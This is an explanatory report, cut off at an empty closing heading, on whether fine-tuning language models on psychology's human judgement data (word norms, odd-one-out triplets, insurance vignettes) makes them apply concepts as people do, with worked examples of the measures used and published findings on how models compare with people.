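# Can fine-tuning on human judgement data make a language model use concepts as people do?

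## What is human concept use, and what data record it?

Large language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They use words like "water", "vegetable" and "unlikely" fluently. Psychologists have spent more than fifty years recording how people use such words, by asking volunteers to rate, compare, list and classify things. Some researchers now train language models further on those records, hoping that the models will then apply concepts the way people do. It is still unclear whether such training changes how a model uses concepts in general, or only makes it better at predicting answers like those in the training data.

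A model and a person can use the same word but disagree about what it covers. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested models on insurance disputes that turn on the ordinary meaning of a phrase. In one case, Belinda's home policy covers damage from a "sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". She fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. Only 17% of the people who judged the case thought the policy covered the damage. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave "covered" a probability 0.85 higher than "not covered". The question drew attention to the words "internal source", which surely describe a bathtub, but people presumably didn't count paint as water.

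GPT-4 is an old model, but newer ones still differ from people in quieter ways. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, up to GPT-5.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". On "possible" they averaged about 51, against about 37 for people. (People split on this word, some placing it near zero and others near fifty, so 37 describes rather few of them.)

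Concept use means how a person or model applies a concept: what they count as an instance, how typical or similar they judge things to be, and what they infer from the classification. The definition covers only behaviour because philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main candidates: a mental representation, an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. On the ability view, having the concept of a cat might amount to telling cats from non-cats and drawing certain inferences about cats, which is very close to concept use as defined here. Cognitive scientists mostly prefer mental representations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accordingly separates the concept, which refers to things in the world, from the stored information that a thinker uses to categorise and infer. Someone who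 believes that arthritis occurs in muscles, for example, still has a concept of arthritis but applies it wrongly. Records of people's judgements are evidence about the stored information, so a model could match human usage closely without settling what a concept is.

People treat most everyday categories as graded, so a model needs more data to learn them than it would to learn a definition such as "a bachelor is an unmarried man". People accept a penguin as a bird but judge it an odd one, and they classify atypical members more slowly and less accurately than typical ones. They also reason from theories about what makes a thing what it is. Children, for example, reliably hold that a skunk which comes to look and behave like a cat is still a skunk. Psychologists now largely accept that people draw on typical features, remembered examples and theories at different times, even for the same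 category.

### What a model could match

A model could match people's judgements about particular cases, the similarity structure behind those judgements, or the way people extend a concept to new cases. Matching people in one of these ways does not guarantee matching them in the others.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) uses an image classifier as a warning. The classifier had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Its labels look correct as long as the wolves stand in snow, but it goes wrong when a wolf stands on grass.

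A model's similarity structure can also match people's even when its answers do not. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. They read each model's choice from its internal vectors (the lists of numbers by which it represents words) and also prompted it for an answer. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the choices read from the vectors at the best layer agreed with the human majority 80% of the time. Its prompted answers agreed 44% of the time, no better than guessing.

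Extension is the hardest of the three to test with a fixed list of items, because people invent categories as they need them. Someone moving house might use the category "things to sell at a garage sale", which no table of word ratings contains. People may also disagree about unfamiliar cases, which makes it harder to choose a target.

### How researchers record concept use

In a triplet task, a person picks the odd one out of three things, or says which of two is more like a third. The largest collection of these judgements uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12,340 online participants made 4.7 million judgements by answering "Which is the odd one out?" about sets of three objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. The 1,854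 objects make about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so people have judged fewer than one in two hundred. An algorithm estimates the rest by giving every object a position in a space with a limited number of dimensions and adjusting the positions until objects that people judged similar lie close together.

With the choice format, people don't have to agree on what "seven out of ten similar" means, but they may still have different kinds of similarity in mind. Linhardt and colleagues used a collection of 10,107 word triplets. In total, 1,322 raters judged 2,555 of the triplets, and each of those received at least 17 judgements. One item asks whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat". Most people chose "meow", but "rat" was closer in the vectors of every model without instruction training. Neither answer is a mistake, because a rat is the same sort of thing as a cat and people associate meowing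 with cats.

Researchers usually average people's ratings of single words and publish the resulting table, which psychologists call norms. The Lancaster norms record how strongly people experience what a word names through each of the senses. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives their size as 40,000 English words. The Glasgow norms cover about 5,500 words on nine scales, including how pleasant and how arousing a word is. In older, smaller studies, people rated how typical items are of a category. According to *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch collected such ratings for 552 items in ten categories, with an orange as a prototypical fruit and a squash as a poorer one. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg covered 449 items in 18 categories, including clothing, where a dress is typical and a bandaid much less so. They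 also recorded how certain people were that each item belonged to its category.

In free association tasks, people can answer with any word. The Small World of Words project shows people a cue word and asks for the first three words that come to mind, and its English norms cover more than 12,000 cues. A related task names a category and asks for members. When asked for a vegetable, 11% of people say "tomato" first. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put the same kind of request to 105 language models, and "tomato" made up 0.2% of their answers, while "carrot" made up 92%. This is a large difference in which vegetable comes first, but it doesn't show that the models exclude tomatoes from the category. The results also depend on who answered. Parikh's human figures come from American undergraduates around 2004, two-thirds of whom named the United States when asked for a country.

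In feature-listing studies, people give more than a one-word answer for each concept. Given "art", a person might list a painting, a feeling of awe and a favourite concert. Chlapanis and colleagues drew on two such studies of mainly abstract words, one with 296 German nouns and one with 354 words. Someone then has to sort the answers into types such as sensory, emotional or social, which adds a layer of judgement. When two of the paper's authors independently sorted properties that models had produced, they agreed on 68.9% of them.

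Of the available data, people's verdicts on short stories most resemble real disputes about concepts. The story of Belinda's bathtub is one of a set of 138 about insurance. More than 1,300 American native speakers of English answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide", giving about 30 judgements per story. In other stories, a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) gives the example of a host who bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. A guest in dirty boots violates both the wording and the purpose of the rule, while a barefoot guest with clean feet violates neither. A guest in brand-new shoes violates only the wording. Experiments find that people give weight to both wording and purpose when they judge whether someone broke a rule.

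The more useful data for training a model are scarcer. Single-word ratings exist for tens of thousands of words but show little about how people apply those words to a messy situation. The stories do show this, but the insurance set has only 138.

### Base models, post-training, fine-tuning and adapters

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it continues with plausible text, which may not include an answer. Everything it has learned about concepts comes from patterns in human writing.

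Post-training is all the training after that stage. Developers typically train the model first on example questions with good answers, then on people's or other models' preferences between answers, or with automatic rewards. Post-training alone can change concept use a great deal. Parikh followed an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its training stages and compared its answers to requests like "Name a tree" with the most common answer among the 105 models. The base model gave the common answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after training on example answers and barely changed in later stages. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer at all. The base model already ranked the common answer above the other leading candidates in 68% of categories, so much of the effect of post-training was to make the model more often give the answers it already ranked highly.

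The shift need not be towards people's judgements, either. Purushothama and colleagues ran the insurance stories on Llama-8B, an open model from Meta, before and after instruction training. With the plainest wording of the question, the base version favoured "covered" in 80 of the 138 stories, and the instruction-trained version favoured it in none. The majority of people chose "covered" in 84.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model produces an answer, and the training procedure measures how far it is from the recorded answer, then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the difference. Here the recorded answers would be human judgements, such as a rating of how strongly "velvet" relates to touch, or a choice of the odd one out among three objects.

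Adapters reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. The original weights stay fixed, and training changes only a small set of added ones. In LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, the addition to a large matrix of weights is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of width 8 have 65,536 in total, or about 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter recovers the original model exactly, so researchers can easily compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

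### Why shared concepts matter, and why shared words are not enough

Much writing on AI safety is about how to make AI systems act on human values. Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems must first share concepts. Their simplest case is a young child and an adult dividing juice between a tall thin glass and a short wide one. The child, who does not yet have the adult's concept of volume, believes that the tall glass holds more even after watching someone pour equal amounts into both. Both may want a fair division and still fail to agree on one, because they disagree about how much juice is in each glass. Telling an AI system to be fair or to avoid harm would run into the same problem if "fair" and "harm" covered different cases for the system than for the person.

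The juice case shows that a mismatch in concepts can block agreement on values. It is weaker evidence that concepts must always be settled first, because people get along with different notions of love and democracy, and they often find out where their concepts differ by arguing about what to do. Rane and colleagues allow for much of this. They propose as a standard the degree of shared understanding that people have with one another, including the ability to sort out differences in conversation. For example, two people can still talk about apples when one pictures a red apple and the other a green one.

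Rane and colleagues argue firmly that fluent language does not establish shared concepts, using a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and the pointing fits all three equally well. People can easily dismiss the odd readings of each other's words because they have similar bodies and lives, but they have less reason to dismiss them when the speaker is a language model. Rane and colleagues also write that nobody knows whether training on human feedback, which works on behaviour, leads a system to form human-like concepts at all.

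Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make this doubt testable in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in only a few, structured ways, so a short set of well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. For example, someone who can define a haiku correctly almost certainly understands what one is. The same inference holds for a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

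The study tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still got a little over a quarter of yes-or-no classifications wrong, and failed 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example. Current models may well do better. But however much the scores improve, a result that would show understanding in a person need not show it in a model, especially if the model was trained on the kind of question in the test. If a person's ratings agreed with the Lancaster norms across thousands of words, it would be unreasonable to doubt that the person knew what the words meant. A fine-tuned model could reach the same agreement by learning how the raters tend to use the scale.

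The framework assumes that each concept has one correct interpretation. This assumption suits haiku and Nash equilibrium, but it suits words like "possible" much less well. For those words, a model should match the spread of human answers.

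## How can one tell whether a model uses concepts as people do?

A model can match people well on one measure and badly on another. The loosest measures only require it to rank words in roughly the right order, while the strictest require it to predict which answer a particular person will give.

### Average ratings and the noise ceiling

The simplest test is to ask a model to rate the words in a set of norms, then correlate its ratings with the human averages. The usual formula is the Pearson correlation:

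r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is people's average rating of word i, yᵢ is the model's rating, and the bars mark means. Suppose people rate from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience three things by touch. On average they give velvet 5, bread 3 and thunder 1, while a model gives 4, 5 and 3. People's ratings differ from their mean by 2, 0 and −2, and the model's differ from its own mean by 0, 1 and −1, so r = 2/√(8 × 2) = 0.5.

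A second model gives 5, 4.5 and 4. Its correlation is a perfect 1, even though it rates thunder 4 out of 5 for touch, because shifting or squeezing a model's whole scale leaves r unchanged. Models made this kind of error with the probability words discussed earlier. They ranked the words as people do but placed "possible" about 14 points too high. Researchers can catch such errors by also reporting the average size of the error.

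How the model's rating is calculated also matters, because models tend to answer in whole numbers. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) recommend averaging the possible answers, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, where these are available. If a model rates the familiarity of "zucchini" as 3 with probability 0.1, 4 with probability 0.5 and 5 with probability 0.4, its rating is 0.3 + 2 + 2 = 4.3. They also recommend checking for systematic errors even when the model's ratings correlate well with people's. GPT-4, for example, rated words with opposite meanings as more similar than people did.

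Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the human averages are partly noise. Different volunteers would have produced slightly different averages. To estimate how different, a researcher splits the raters at random into two halves, averages each half's ratings, and correlates the two sets of averages. Each half has only half the raters, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the result upwards to give the reliability of the full average:

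reliability = 2r_half / (1 + r_half)

The noise ceiling for a model's correlation is the square root of the reliability. (The square root comes in because only the human side of the comparison is noisy. A perfect model would give the true averages exactly.)

For example, a model could have a raw correlation of 0.78 with each of two invented sets of norms. In the first set, the halves correlate at 0.9, so the reliability is 1.8/1.9 = 0.95 and the ceiling is 0.97. The model has reached 80% of the ceiling and could still improve a good deal. In the second set, the halves correlate at 0.5, so the reliability is 1/1.5 = 0.67 and the ceiling is 0.82. Here 0.78 is over 95% of the ceiling, and further training on these averages could achieve very little.

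This calculation treats all disagreement between people as noise, which is wrong for a word like "possible", where people really are split. A model could reach the ceiling on the average rating without capturing that split.

Many papers instead compare a model with how well one person agrees with the rest. In the word triplets that Linhardt and colleagues used, the average rater agreed with the majority 82% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, did so 83% of the time. A model can score well above the figure for people, since always giving the majority answer would score 100%, though no real person answers that way. Conde and colleagues note that models' ratings have sometimes been closer to the human average than individual people's ratings are. "Human-level" on this measure therefore means about as close to the majority or average answer as a typical person is, and a model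 can exceed that without resembling any individual person.

### Similarity structure

Ratings cover words one at a time. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how a whole set of things relate to one another. The researcher tabulates the similarity of every pair of items for people, does the same for the model, and correlates the two tables:

RSA score = corr[S_people(i, j), S_model(i, j)], over all pairs i < j

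For a model, the similarity of two words is usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Four words make six pairs, as in this invented example:

| Pair | People | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| snake, lizard | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| snake, turtle | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| lizard, turtle | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| snake, hammer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| lizard, hammer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| turtle, hammer | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The correlation is high, at 0.81, because the model separates reptiles from hammers. But the model is wrong about how similar the reptiles are to each other. People judge the snake to be most like the lizard, while in the model it is most like the turtle. On the three reptile pairs alone, the correlation is −0.93.

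Something similar happens with real data. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compared people's odd-one-out choices among 40 words with the vectors of several models. The match depended critically on a single dimension, how concrete or abstract the words were. Comparing close neighbours can help guard against this. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calculates what share of each word's k nearest neighbours is the same in both tables. With k = 1, this measure reveals the error in the example above, because none of the three reptiles keeps its nearest neighbour.

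Procrustes analysis compares maps instead of tables: spaces of the kind that researchers built from the THINGS judgements, one for people and one for the model. The two maps may differ in size and orientation, so the analysis shifts, rotates and rescales the model's map until it fits the human one as closely as possible. The score is the share of the human map's variance that the fitted map explains:

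R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors after fitting) / (sum of squares of the human map)

Studdiford and colleagues used this as their main measure when they compared 77 models, and they found that instruction-tuned models match people better than base models do.

A model can explain 89% of the variance in people's placements even if it puts dogs halfway between cats and hammers. Suppose people place cat at 0, dog at 1 and hammer at 5 on a one-dimensional map, while a model places them at 0, 1 and 2. Measured from their mean, the human positions are −2, −1 and 3, and their squares add up to 14. The model's are −1, 0 and 1, and multiplying them by 2.5 gives the best fit, at −2.5, 0 and 2.5. The squared errors are 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.5, so R² = 1 − 1.5/14 = 0.89.

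In Studdiford and colleagues' data, RSA scores correlated highly with Procrustes scores, so the choice of items may matter more than the choice between these two measures. But measures can disagree completely. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such methods, gives the example of one system that encodes signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in 1%, and another that does the reverse. Under a regression that predicts one system from the other, they count as identical, because each contains both signals. Under RSA they come out as very dissimilar, because most neurons in one encode a different signal from most neurons in the other. Regression is more useful if one cares about what information is present, and RSA if one cares about how much of the system's activity that information accounts for. The survey recommends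 using several measures where possible, and testing any fitted mapping on held-out data, because a flexible enough mapping can probably turn almost any set of vectors into any other.

### The spread of answers

All of these measures use averages or pooled choices. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no", while a model gives "yes" a probability of 90%. The model's most probable answer matches the majority's, but its probabilities greatly understate how much people disagree.

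Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang (2026), in *ALIGN*, use two distances between response distributions to compare models with national surveys. The first is the Jensen-Shannon distance. It compares the human distribution P and the model's distribution Q with the average of the two, M:

JS distance = √[½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M)], where D(P‖M) = Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ)

In this case M is 75/25. D(P‖M) is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.078, and the same calculation for D(Q‖M) gives 0.105. Their average is 0.091, and the distance is the square root of that, 0.30. With logarithms in base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

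The second is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Liu and colleagues add up the running differences between P and Q along the list of options and divide by the number of options, n:

EM distance = (1/n) Σ|δᵢ|, where δᵢ = (P₁ + … + Pᵢ) − (Q₁ + … + Qᵢ)

After "yes" the running difference is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and after "no" it is back to 0. The distance is 0.3/2 = 0.15.

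The earth mover's distance is the better choice when the options have an order. Suppose the options are "yes", "can't decide" and "no", and every person answers "yes". A model that always answers "can't decide" and a model that always answers "no" both have a Jensen-Shannon distance of 1, but their earth mover's distances are 1/3 and 2/3, because "no" is further from "yes". For options with no natural order, such as kinds of vegetable, the earth mover's distance would depend on the arbitrary order of the list, so the Jensen-Shannon distance makes more sense.

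Distances are also affected by sampling noise. The insurance stories described earlier have about 30 answers each, so a story on which 60% of the population would say "covered" could easily show 70% in the sample. A model that matched the population's 60/40 split would then have a Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.09 from the sample. With so few answers, a small difference in distance is weak evidence that one model matches people better than another.

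These distances also treat each question separately. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues that a model that represents a population should also reproduce the correlations between questions. Suppose half of people count both a tomato and a cucumber as vegetables and the other half count neither. A model that answers each question by tossing a separate coin matches both distributions, but half the time it counts only one of them as a vegetable, which nobody in the population does.

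The most demanding measure is the probability that the model gave to each answer that each person actually chose. Researchers usually report it as an average surprise (also known as cross-entropy), which is lower for better predictions:

average surprise = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(answerᵢ)

If six out of ten people answer "yes", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 90% has an average surprise of (6 × 0.152 + 4 × 3.322)/10 = 1.42 bits. A model that gives "yes" 60% has 0.97 bits, and one that gives it 50%, like a coin toss, has 1 bit. The 90% model therefore does worse than a coin toss, even though it favours the majority answer.

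A model that treats everyone alike can't get its average surprise below 0.97 bits here. To do better, it has to predict each person's answer, for instance from their earlier ones. A model that had learned that people who reject tomatoes also reject cucumbers would improve this way. If a model gave 90% probability to the answer each of the ten people actually gave, its average surprise would fall to 0.15 bits.

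### Answers and activations

Researchers can apply most of these measures either to a model's answers or to its activations, the internal vectors it computes while producing an answer, and the results can differ. Two systems can give identical answers from very different representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to quicksort and bubblesort, which work very differently but produce the same sorted list. When two systems give different answers, the difference may lie in their representations or in the step from representation to answer.

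Linhardt and colleagues found that the vectors of the small Qwen model described earlier matched people far better than its answers did. The reverse was true of a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its answers agreed with the human majority on 80% of triplets, while the vectors at its best layer reached no more than 71%. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons at length before answering may not need its vectors to be so easy to read.

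The layer that best matches a model's behaviour can also depend on how the researcher presents the word. Schiekiera and colleagues compared the activations of eight models with the same models' choices among 5,000 nouns. In each trial, a model picked the two words out of 16 that were most closely related to a cue. Activations matched choices best about 30% of the way through the network when the word came in a short prompt about its meaning or the task, and about 72% of the way through when the researchers averaged over 50 ordinary sentences containing the word. Averaged over layers and prompts, a model's activations correlated at 0.43 with its own choices and at 0.74 with the activations of the other seven models, so a model's answers reflect its activations only roughly.

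Studdiford and colleagues used models' answers because no general method exists for finding which parts of a model carry human-like knowledge of concepts across different model families, and because giving people and models the same test is fairer. Answers also fit the definition of concept use as behaviour. But activations help in interpreting the effects of fine-tuning. If training made the Qwen model's answers as human-like as its vectors, the obvious explanation would be that its answers had come to reflect similarities it already represented. If the vectors also changed, training would have done more than change how the model answers.

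### Published norms in the training text

Language models learn from the internet, which includes the best-known norms, so a model may have been trained on the same ratings that a researcher uses to test it. Conde and colleagues call this data contamination and consider it a crucial pitfall. A model trained on the concreteness ratings for "table" and "freedom" can repeat them without being able to rate a word whose rating wasn't in its training data.

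*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the items accurately, score them, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. This is only indirect evidence about word norms. A table of 40,000 ratings is much harder to memorise than a short questionnaire, but memorising part of it can still inflate a model's scores.

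Holding out some of the words during fine-tuning doesn't rule out contamination. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on 80% of the Lancaster norms and tests it on the other 20%, the base model may already have read all of them. Contamination can also make fine-tuning look less useful than it is, by raising the model's score before fine-tuning starts. Conde and colleagues describe a case in which fine-tuning on 2,000 English ratings of the age at which people learn words improved little on the base model. They suggest that models already know English well or that the ratings were in the original training data, but it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

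The most reliable way to avoid testing a model on norms it has memorised is to collect new ratings, preferably for words that no published norms cover. Researchers can also use norms published after the model's training ended, though outsiders can't verify the date a company gives. For the few models with fully public training data, researchers can search that data for the norms. Statistical methods for detecting memorised text also work on closed models, but they can miss cases.

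### Agreement across tasks

People use the same concept for many purposes, and their answers in different tasks largely fit together. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether this was also true of the models of the time. For people, they mapped the similarities among 30 things, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians, in three ways. The first map used features that Belgian students had listed in Dutch, the second used a triplet task done by 18 American online workers, and the third used ten workers' ratings of all 435 pairs on a scale from 1 to 7. The feature and triplet maps shared 96% of their variance, the feature and rating maps 84%, and the triplet and rating maps 72%, so the structure stayed largely the same across languages, countries and tasks.

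GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, then did the same tasks, including answering 17,400 yes-or-no questions about whether each thing had each feature. The map from its feature answers explained 78% to 89% of the variance in the three human maps, and the map from its triplet choices explained 69% to 82%. The map from its pair ratings explained only 14% to 51%, and it explained less than half the variance in the model's other two maps.

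This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. GPT-3's feature and triplet maps shared 72% of their variance, the same as the least similar pair of human maps, so most of the incoherence came from the pair ratings. Perhaps GPT-3 was bad at using a seven-point scale. The choice of items also made agreement easier, because tools and reptiles differ so much that a map can match people's fairly well just by separating the two, as with the hammer above. Even so, a researcher who had collected only GPT-3's features would have concluded that its concepts were very like people's, while one with only its pair ratings would have concluded the opposite.

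GPT-3 is old, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with current models. The closest later work, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), used vectors from Llama 3 70B to predict people's similarity judgements, their categories, and their ratings of things on particular features. The same vectors were useful for all three, which suggests that newer models have a more coherent structure than GPT-3's answers did. But the predictions came from vectors, and the model's answers might have been less consistent.

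In Schiekiera and colleagues' study of eight models, the correlation between answers and activations was 0.43 when the models chose from a list but 0.18 when they produced free associations. The researchers attribute the drop to sparse data, since two cues rarely bring up the same words when any word is allowed. The same could happen with people, but the study had no human participants. Suresh and colleagues' design is better in this respect because it shows how much agreement between tasks to expect from people.

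A good score on one kind of rating is weak evidence about concept use in general, because results can vary even between similar kinds. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) reports that untrained models' ratings are much more reliable for some properties than for others, and that their predictions of word and sentence memorability did not correlate with people's data.

### A checklist

A convincing test of a fine-tuned model should include at least four things:

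- Held-out words. For similarity data, the researcher should hold out whole words and not just pairs, because a model trained on "cat, rat" and "dog, rat" already has a good clue about "cat, dog". Schiekiera and colleagues put 80% of their words in one group and 20% in another, and formed pairs only within each group. If the norms are public, some of the test words should have new ratings.
- Held-out people. If the same volunteers supply the training answers and the test answers, a model gets credit for learning their quirks. Raters from another region or age group make a harder test than more raters from the same pool. The noise ceiling should come from the people in the test.
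- A second task, preferably one that looks quite different. Liu and colleagues trained models on word associations and tested them on survey questions about values. A model trained on ratings of touch and smell could choose the odd one out of three objects, or judge the insurance stories.
- Reworded instructions and reordered options. In Linhardt and colleagues' triplets, people chose the first option 70% of the time, so a model that always picks the first option would score 70% unless the researcher shuffles them. With the shortest wording of the question, most models scored about zero, because they answered in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. That kind of failure has nothing to do with concepts, and researchers should count it separately. A harsher version changes what the instructions mean, as critics have done with Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology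 experiments. A model trained to pick the most similar word should change its answer when the question asks for the least similar one.

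## How closely do models match people before any such training?

Without fine-tuning on human judgement data, language models already rate many words much as people do. They match people less well on the senses and movement, and far less well when they describe a word freely instead of rating it. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether ordinary post-training brings models closer to people. This matters because most models someone might want to fine-tune are assistants, which have already been post-trained.

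### Ratings of words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words on the 18 scales of the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Seven of the scales cover general properties, such as how pleasant, big or easy to picture a thing is. Six cover the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five cover movements of body parts, such as the hands or the torso.

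The models matched people best on the general properties, less well on the senses and least well on movement. The researchers compared each model's agreement with individual people against people's agreement with one another. For the general properties, the model's agreement was not detectably lower in 16 of 28 comparisons (four models on seven scales). The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

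GPT-4 achieved all six of those sensory and movement successes. On vision, touch and hand movements, it agreed with individual people better than they agreed with one another. Hearing was its weakest sense. Its results were less favourable in a similarity analysis. Across OpenAI's two models, the match with people was only slightly weaker for the senses than for the general properties, but much weaker for movement. Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement.

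The general ratings all come from the Glasgow norms and the others all from Lancaster, so differences between the two surveys could explain some of the gap in raw correlations. The comparison with pairs of people is more reliable because it compares the model with people who used the same scale.

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely tied to sight in people's ratings. How closely a scale is tied to sight accounts for about 70% of the variation in that improvement across scales, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Images may well have helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from image training when they compared open models on the similarity of objects.

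More recent models also rate words well. Chlapanis and colleagues had 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, and the best model's correlation with people was within about 0.1 of the correlation between people. The same models did much worse at listing properties of abstract nouns. For each noun, the researchers calculated what share of the properties were sensory, emotional, social or mere verbal associations, and correlated these shares with people's. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.30. Models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models gave better ratings but not more human-like lists.

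A model can therefore rate a word's emotional content much as people do and still leave feelings out when it describes the word. Training such a model on ratings would probably improve its ratings only slightly, and it's unclear whether the training would improve its descriptions.

### Emotions that are too neat

Models also draw sharper lines between some concepts than people do. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), whose latest version covers models from 2026, tests this with 270 everyday situations covering 15 emotions. The researchers asked 72 Americans and eight models to imagine being in these situations and feeling a named emotion, such as guilt, and then to rate the situations on 17 scales, such as how pleasant they were or how much effort they took.

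Every model rated situations with the same emotion, such as guilt, more alike than people did, and rated situations with different emotions, such as shame and anger, less alike. This made the emotion easier to work out from the models' ratings than from people's. A simple classifier that predicted the emotion from the ratings scored 0.26 out of 1 on people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models'. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, two of the newest models in the study, showed this pattern most strongly.

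The result held when the researchers controlled for sampling noise, and when they left the name of the emotion out of the models' questions. Noise could account for some of the difference, since each situation had only about four human raters, who agreed modestly with one another, and random disagreement would blur the human categories. But much of the disagreement was consistent. A person who rated half of the situations unusually tended to rate the other half unusually in the same way (a correlation of 0.66).

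To find out when the sharp categories appear, the researchers followed the open model OLMo 3 7B through its training. After the first stage, it separated emotions less sharply than people do. It separated them much more sharply after a later stage of base-model training on text heavy in reasoning. Post-training then made the model more decisive about which number to give, but hardly changed how sharply it separated emotions. So a recent base model may already have categories that are too sharp, and starting from one would not avoid the problem.

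### Two opposite results on post-training

The earlier finding that instruction-tuned models match people better than base models do comes from Studdiford and colleagues, who gave each model 35,000 triplet questions about 128 of the THINGS objects. For each question, the model chose which of two objects was more like a third. The difference between the two groups was about five times its standard error (t = 5.11). Instruction tuning was also the strongest predictor of a good match after the researchers accounted for size and other design choices, and they got the same result with 213 emotion words. The table shows the share of variance in the human map that some of the models explain.

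| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.414 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.092 | 0.085 |

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. A model reads the transcript of one person's session, and its score is the average negative log probability it assigns to that person's answers. Some of those answers are mistakes, as when a participant who was asked which compound words are real English words rejected "seaplane".

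Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average effect size (Cohen's d, the difference in average score divided by the spread of the scores) was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. These effects are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, then at a d of 0.11 a randomly chosen score from the tuned model would be worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time.

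But the gap has grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The choice of models therefore explains part of the conflict with Studdiford and colleagues. Their table includes Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, where Binz and colleagues found hardly any loss, but no matched pairs from Qwen3 or later. It does not explain why Qwen2.5 7B made a fourfold gain on the triplets.

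### Pooled choices and individual answers

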